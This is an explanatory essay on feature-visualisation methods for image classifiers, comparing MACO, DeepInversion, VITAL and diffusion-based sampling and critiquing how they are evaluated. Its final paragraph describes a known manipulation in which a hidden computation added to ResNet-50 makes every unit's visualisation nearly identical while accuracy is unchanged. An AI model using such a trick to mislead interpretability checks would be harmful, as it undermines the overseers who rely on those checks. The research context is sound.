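Activation maximisation works less well on many of the networks that came after GoogLeNet. On a large ResNet or a vision transformer, older methods tend to fill the picture with copies of one small motif and cover it in fine texture. Several newer methods therefore also require the picture to match the frequencies or internal activations of real photographs. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell which parts come from the network.

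### Repetition and noise in larger networks

The repetition follows largely from what the search maximises. ResNet-50 averages each channel over a 7 × 7 grid before its linear classifier, so apart from the constant, the logit of class c is

z_c = (1/49) Σ_{x,y} w_c · a[x, y],

where a[x, y] is the vector of channel activations at one position. Suppose a dog's snout covers four positions and adds 10 to the sum at each. One snout then raises the logit by 40/49, or about 0.8, and six snouts raise it by 4.9. The sixth is worth as much as the first, although a real dog has only one.

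In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximised the sum of a unit's activations over all the patches of an image, which also rewards copies. They found that the last layer of a vision transformer behaves much like averaging, because it spreads the same information to every patch. When they applied the classifier to the vector of a single patch, it was right 75.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 84.2 per cent for the usual summary vector.

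Fine texture is a separate problem. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used Olah and colleagues' method to make pictures for all 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer. On average, the pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. They argue that the scaling that slows down high frequencies stops working when a network is too deep, and they report that adding more random transformations does not help.

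The choice of unit also matters. In the transformer that Ghiasi and colleagues studied most, the vectors used to exchange information between patches have 768 values, and pictures for these units were mostly high-frequency patterns. Pictures were much more readable for a layer that expands each vector to 3,072 values. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that many features share each unit in the smaller space. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) offer some support in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. They maximised the six units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction and tested whether the picture preserved what had driven that prediction. For a vision transformer, top-1 accuracy on this test was 0.11 with the network's own units and 0.99 with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For ResNet-50, the network's own units did slightly better, at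 0.92 compared with 0.83. The search method was the same for both sets of pictures, so on a transformer the choice of what to maximise can matter more than the regulariser.

### MACO: fixed strengths, free phases

The method that Yamauchi and colleagues used was MACO, which Fel and colleagues designed to remove the excess of high frequencies. If F is the Fourier transform, and r and φ are the strengths and phases of an image's waves, MACO builds the picture as

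x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

with every strength fixed at its average over a large set of photographs. Searching only over the phases halves the number of values and leaves no penalty to tune. Fel and colleagues chose to keep the phases free because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. They use only two random transformations, added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image.

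MACO cannot produce exact tiling because it fixes every frequency at its natural strength, and a pattern that repeats exactly eight times across an image contains only every eighth frequency in that direction. It can still produce irregular copies, and the random crops may make them more likely, because the search then rewards images in which every quarter activates the unit.

Fel and colleagues made 500 class pictures for each of three networks, two of them vision transformers. In the networks' intermediate layers, MACO's pictures were 19 to 40 per cent closer to photographs of their class than those made with the older Fourier method. Other networks also classified them correctly more often. When the pictures were made from a ResNet, six other networks assigned the intended class to 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's pictures, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of those made with the older method.

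In the 174-person occlusion test that *Sparks of Explainability* also describes, participants chose correctly significantly more often with MACO's pictures than with the older ones, which were not significantly better than no pictures. The test used only class outputs, so it gives no evidence about units inside the network.

Making the pictures look more natural lowers the activation they reach. On one transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the logit from about 5 to 12, but made the pictures less like photographs. Fel and colleagues also accept that an informative picture may sometimes need to depart from the natural balance of frequencies, and MACO doesn't allow such departures.

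### DeepInversion: stored means and variances

A natural balance of frequencies does not guarantee natural activations inside the network. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, had already added a constraint on those activations, without needing any photographs. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel during training and store a running mean and variance of its activations. Their method, DeepInversion, raises the score of a chosen class while penalising

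Σ_l ‖μ_l − m_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l − v_l‖,

where μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances in layer l for a batch of synthetic images, and m_l and v_l are the stored values.

Yin and colleagues wanted images that could replace a missing training set. They trained a new ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only synthetic images and the outputs of a trained ResNet-34. With ordinary penalties on the pixels, the new network reached 30.0 per cent accuracy. Adding the penalty on activations raised this to 91.4 per cent, compared with 95.4 per cent for the ResNet-34. The images therefore contained much of what a network needs to learn the classes, though this doesn't mean that people could recognise what they showed.

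DeepInversion needs batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers lack, and it makes pictures of classes rather than of inner units. The stored values also describe the whole training set, so they contain nothing specific to dogs or candles.

Different patterns of activation can also have the same mean and variance. Suppose a channel has the activations (2, 2, 2, 6) in one image and (4, 4, 4, 0) in another. The first has a single peak and the second has equally high values at three of the four positions, but both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. A penalty on means and variances therefore cannot distinguish an image of one object from an image of three weaker copies.

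### Sort-matching in VITAL

*VITAL* compares all the activations in a channel with those of real images. It drops activation maximisation, so no term in its objective rewards a higher response from the unit.

VITAL first selects reference images. For a class, it takes 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, it cuts the training photographs into patches and keeps those with the highest average activation, at most one from each photograph.

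The next step, sort-matching, works on one channel at a time. Suppose the current picture gives a channel the activations (5, 1, 3) at three positions, and a reference image gives it (2, 8, 4). Sorted, the reference values are 2, 4 and 8. The largest goes where the picture's activation is largest, the smallest where it is smallest, and the middle one to the remaining position. The target is therefore (8, 2, 4), and the mean squared error is

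((5 − 8)² + (1 − 2)² + (3 − 4)²) / 3 = 11/3.

A step of gradient descent raises all three activations, the first by three times as much as the others. Comparing the images position by position would give an error of 59/3, mostly because the reference has its peak in a different place. Sort-matching ignores where the peak is, so the object can be anywhere in the picture.

When there are several reference images, VITAL sorts each one's activations before averaging them. For example, activations of (2, 8, 4) and (10, 0, 2) become (2, 4, 8) and (0, 2, 10), which average to (1, 3, 9). Averaging by position would give (6, 4, 3) and lose the strong peak that both images have. The search adds up the errors over the channels of several layers, plus weak penalties on pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

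This discourages repetition directly. If a snout channel is active at 4 of 49 positions in the references, a picture with snouts at 20 positions has 16 activations that should be zero. But because the matching sorts each channel separately, it doesn't record which channels were active at the same place, so eyes and fur can appear in the right amounts but in the wrong arrangement. According to the paper's analysis of failures, the loss of local detail produced an unrealistic structure in a picture of a Persian cat, and people found complex scenes such as an ambulance hard to interpret.

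For inner units, VITAL adds relevance weights. A bird's beak often appears against grass, so the reference patches for a beak unit may activate grass channels that have no effect on the unit. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the unit and scores each earlier activation by how much it contributed. VITAL multiplies activations by these scores before matching them. If a beak channel has activation 5 and relevance 0.8, while a grass channel has activation 6 and relevance 0, the values to match are 4 and 0.

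The main class pictures do not use these weights. When the developers tried them on a kind of mushroom, only the cap and its spore colour remained, because the classifier relied on those. They describe the choice as a trade-off between making a picture easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. Most of VITAL's published scores are therefore based on the more readable but less faithful pictures.

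### Tests on five architectures

To test whether the pictures show the right class, the developers used CLIP, which was not used to make them, to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The table shows how often its first choice was correct. The photographs are ones the network in question had classified correctly.

| Network | Photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Older Fourier method |
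|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 29.9% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | – | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | – | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | – | 17.5% | 10.3% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures for ViT-L-16 more often than it recognised photographs. This is plausible because VITAL matches an average over 50 images, so its pictures may be more typical of the class than any one of those images.

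The comparison probably understates MACO's performance. ResNet-50 assigned only 29.4 per cent of MACO's pictures to the class whose logit they were meant to maximise, whereas in Fel and colleagues' tests other networks recognised at least 82 per cent of the pictures made from a ResNet. The two studies used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes. For 90 inner units of ResNet-50, MACO's pictures also activated the unit less, on average, than the 50 photographs that activated it most. A successful maximising search normally produces pictures that activate the unit more than those photographs do, so the searches that produced these baseline pictures may not have worked well.

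The developers also ran a study with 58 people. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how well class pictures matched a given word. They then rated how well a picture of an inner unit matched photograph patches that strongly activated that unit. VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in both parts. In a third part, participants described a picture without a hint, and a language model measured how close their words came to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

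The third part is the most convincing, because participants in the other parts see a word or a set of patches and so know what to look for. The design of the second part also favours VITAL, since participants judge how well a picture matches patches similar to those whose activations VITAL copied.

A smaller study with 42 people used the occlusion task to test whether they could predict a response, which none of the three parts does. For inner units, participants were right 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL's pictures, 88.9 per cent with MACO's and 87.3 per cent with the older method's. These percentages imply about 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO is about eight answers. The study covered only nine inner units and reports no results for answers given without pictures. The questions must also have been much easier than those in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study, where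 people scored no higher than about 68 per cent with any type of reference image.

### How much the references determine

VITAL starts from real images that someone has already selected, so a recognisable picture may just reproduce what is in them, including backgrounds that the classifier does not use. In one experiment, the developers mixed 20 photographs of other classes into the references for each class of ResNet-50. CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, but ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9 per cent of them. The network had not changed, so the references caused the change in the pictures. When the developers chose references without regard to class or activation, the pictures lost their coherence.

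The pictures are more than copies of the references, however. The search never matches pixels, so a detail that affects none of the matched layers can't pass from the references into the picture. Using test photographs as references instead of training photographs lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 61.6 per cent, so the method does not depend on images the network has seen. But early layers retain most of an image's detail, and matching them alone was enough to reproduce colours and textures. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network would help show how much of the result comes from training, but *VITAL* does not report this control.

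The same dependence applies to polysemantic units. One channel of ResNet-50 responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies. The developers grouped the image patches that activated it most strongly and made a separate picture for each group. The separation is useful, but it came from grouping photographs, so anyone who looked at the groups would already have known that the channel responded to both.

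### Realism scores and the layer-by-layer check

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It runs a set of synthetic images and a set of photographs through a network and compares the two sets of feature vectors:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2}).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average vectors, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. For a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, pictures with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 get an FID of 4 because they vary too little.

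On ResNet-50, DeepInversion had the best FID at 35.8 (lower is better), followed by VITAL at 58.8, MACO at 360.7 and the older Fourier method at 422.4. Yet CLIP classified DeepInversion's images correctly only 29.9 per cent of the time, less than half as often as VITAL's. DeepInversion's objective probably helps its FID, because it matches means and variances over a batch and FID also compares means and variation. With a batch of one image instead of 64, its FID rose to 123.8.

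FID also favours VITAL over the maximising methods, because FID uses features from the penultimate layer. In ResNet-50, each of those features is the average of a channel in the last convolutional stage, which is one of the stages VITAL matches. If sort-matching succeeded perfectly at that stage, R(x) would equal the average representation of the 50 references, because an average does not depend on the order of the values. Its logits would then equal their average logits, and the right class would almost always come first. ResNet-50's 99.9 per cent accuracy on VITAL's pictures and much of their low FID therefore follow almost automatically from the objective. VITAL's developers acknowledge that FID is aligned with the objective.

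The ranking can also depend on which network's features are used to compute FID. The paper's text describes the scores as based on ResNet-50, but the scores in its main table match those computed from each network's own features. For DenseNet-121, DeepInversion does better than VITAL on DenseNet's own features (0.20 against 0.27) but worse on ResNet-50's (93.3 against 79.4). Evaluation with CLIP is less circular than either, but it still can't show whether a recognisable feature came from the network or the references.

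*VITAL* does not report the layer-by-layer check that Geirhos and colleagues recommend for new methods. Matching activations does not guarantee a pass, because the check takes position into account and sort-matching does not. In the three-position example, a picture that reached its target of (8, 2, 4) would have a sort-matching error of zero but a rank correlation of −1 with the reference (2, 8, 4). Over a whole layer, differences between channels would probably raise the correlation, so VITAL may well pass, particularly in late layers.

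Fel and colleagues' measurements in intermediate layers show that MACO's pictures are closer to photographs than those from older methods are. The measurements don't show how the distance between MACO's pictures and photographs compares with the distance between two photographs of the same class.

### Sampling natural images weighted by activation

A single best picture cannot show how a unit responds to ordinary images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes drawing many pictures from a distribution instead. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and s(x) is the activation of a unit or feature, the new distribution is

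q(x) ∝ p(x) e^{β s(x)}.

A larger β puts more weight on strongly activating images. Among all distributions with the same average activation, the weighted distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of natural images.

Suppose a feature has activation 2 for tennis balls, 1 for tennis courts without a ball and 0 for everything else.

| Image | Share of natural images | Share with β = 2.3 | Share with β = 4.6 |
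|---|---|---|---|
| Anything else | 90% | 32% | 1% |
| Court | 9% | 32% | 8% |
| Ball | 1% | 36% | 91% |

With β = 0, the samples are ordinary photographs. As β grows, the samples narrow to the images that activate the feature most strongly, which are the ones activation maximisation looks for. At a moderate β, the samples show both the court and the ball. The paper describes a real feature of this kind in the image network DINOv3. Samples with lower activation showed green surfaces and court markings, while those with the highest activation reliably contained a ball, in more varied surroundings.

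The proposal also explains why the peak of a distribution can be a poor example of it. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in an image independently followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image would be all zeros, but nearly all samples would have a length close to √150,528, or about 388. Regularised maximisation looks for such a peak, so its result can be unlike almost any sample from the distribution.

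Nobody knows p(x) for natural images, so the EnergyDPS method uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes s on it and shifts the current image in the direction that raises s. The result only approximates q(x), because the exact shift is too hard to compute.

They tested the method on features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on DINOv3. The ratings favoured it over MACO, but the average gap on the four-point scale was 0.13 points for one rater and 2.55 for another. The paper also describes its MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly, which Fel and colleagues' method does not do, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the original.

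The diffusion model brings back the difficulty that Nguyen and colleagues faced with learned generators. When the researchers replaced it with one trained only on faces, one of their two measures of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that the pictures should be understood relative to the chosen model. In another test, they steered the pictures towards a caption about a shark while keeping a feature's activation between about 16 and 18, and the subject of the pictures changed markedly. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally strongly, and without the caption the diffusion model largely determines which of them appear. The researchers accept that this can hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

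### Responses beyond the natural range

Maximisation without such a model can still find the right kind of content, but at a strength that natural images may never reach. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied this kind of maximisation to a model that predicts brain-scanner measurements at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They searched for still images that raised the predicted activity of a chosen region above that of the rest of the cortex, with only a mild penalty on the strength of the images' frequencies.

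For a region that responds to faces, all five searches produced eyes, noses or other parts of a face. The strongest picture had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. That is about four times the photograph's response, or 3.6 times if both are measured from the noise level. These responses are a model's predictions rather than brain recordings, and a single photograph cannot show how strongly the best natural image would activate the region.

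The image with the highest response did not show the clearest face, so Bladon and Bent recommend looking at the results of several searches rather than choosing pictures by activation alone. Allowing colour barely changed the response (0.343) but added a pink and teal texture over the face. They regard this texture as adversarial, meaning that it raises the prediction but has little to do with faces.

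Geirhos and colleagues showed how someone could exploit responses beyond the natural range. They modified a layer of ResNet-50 by adding a second computation to each unit, with a constant so negative that the computation stayed at zero for natural images. Activation maximisation pushed the units far enough to switch it on, and it then dominated the search. The search produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the layer, while the network's accuracy did not change. A method that keeps activations within the range of its reference photographs should not trigger this trick, because the added computation stays at zero throughout that range.
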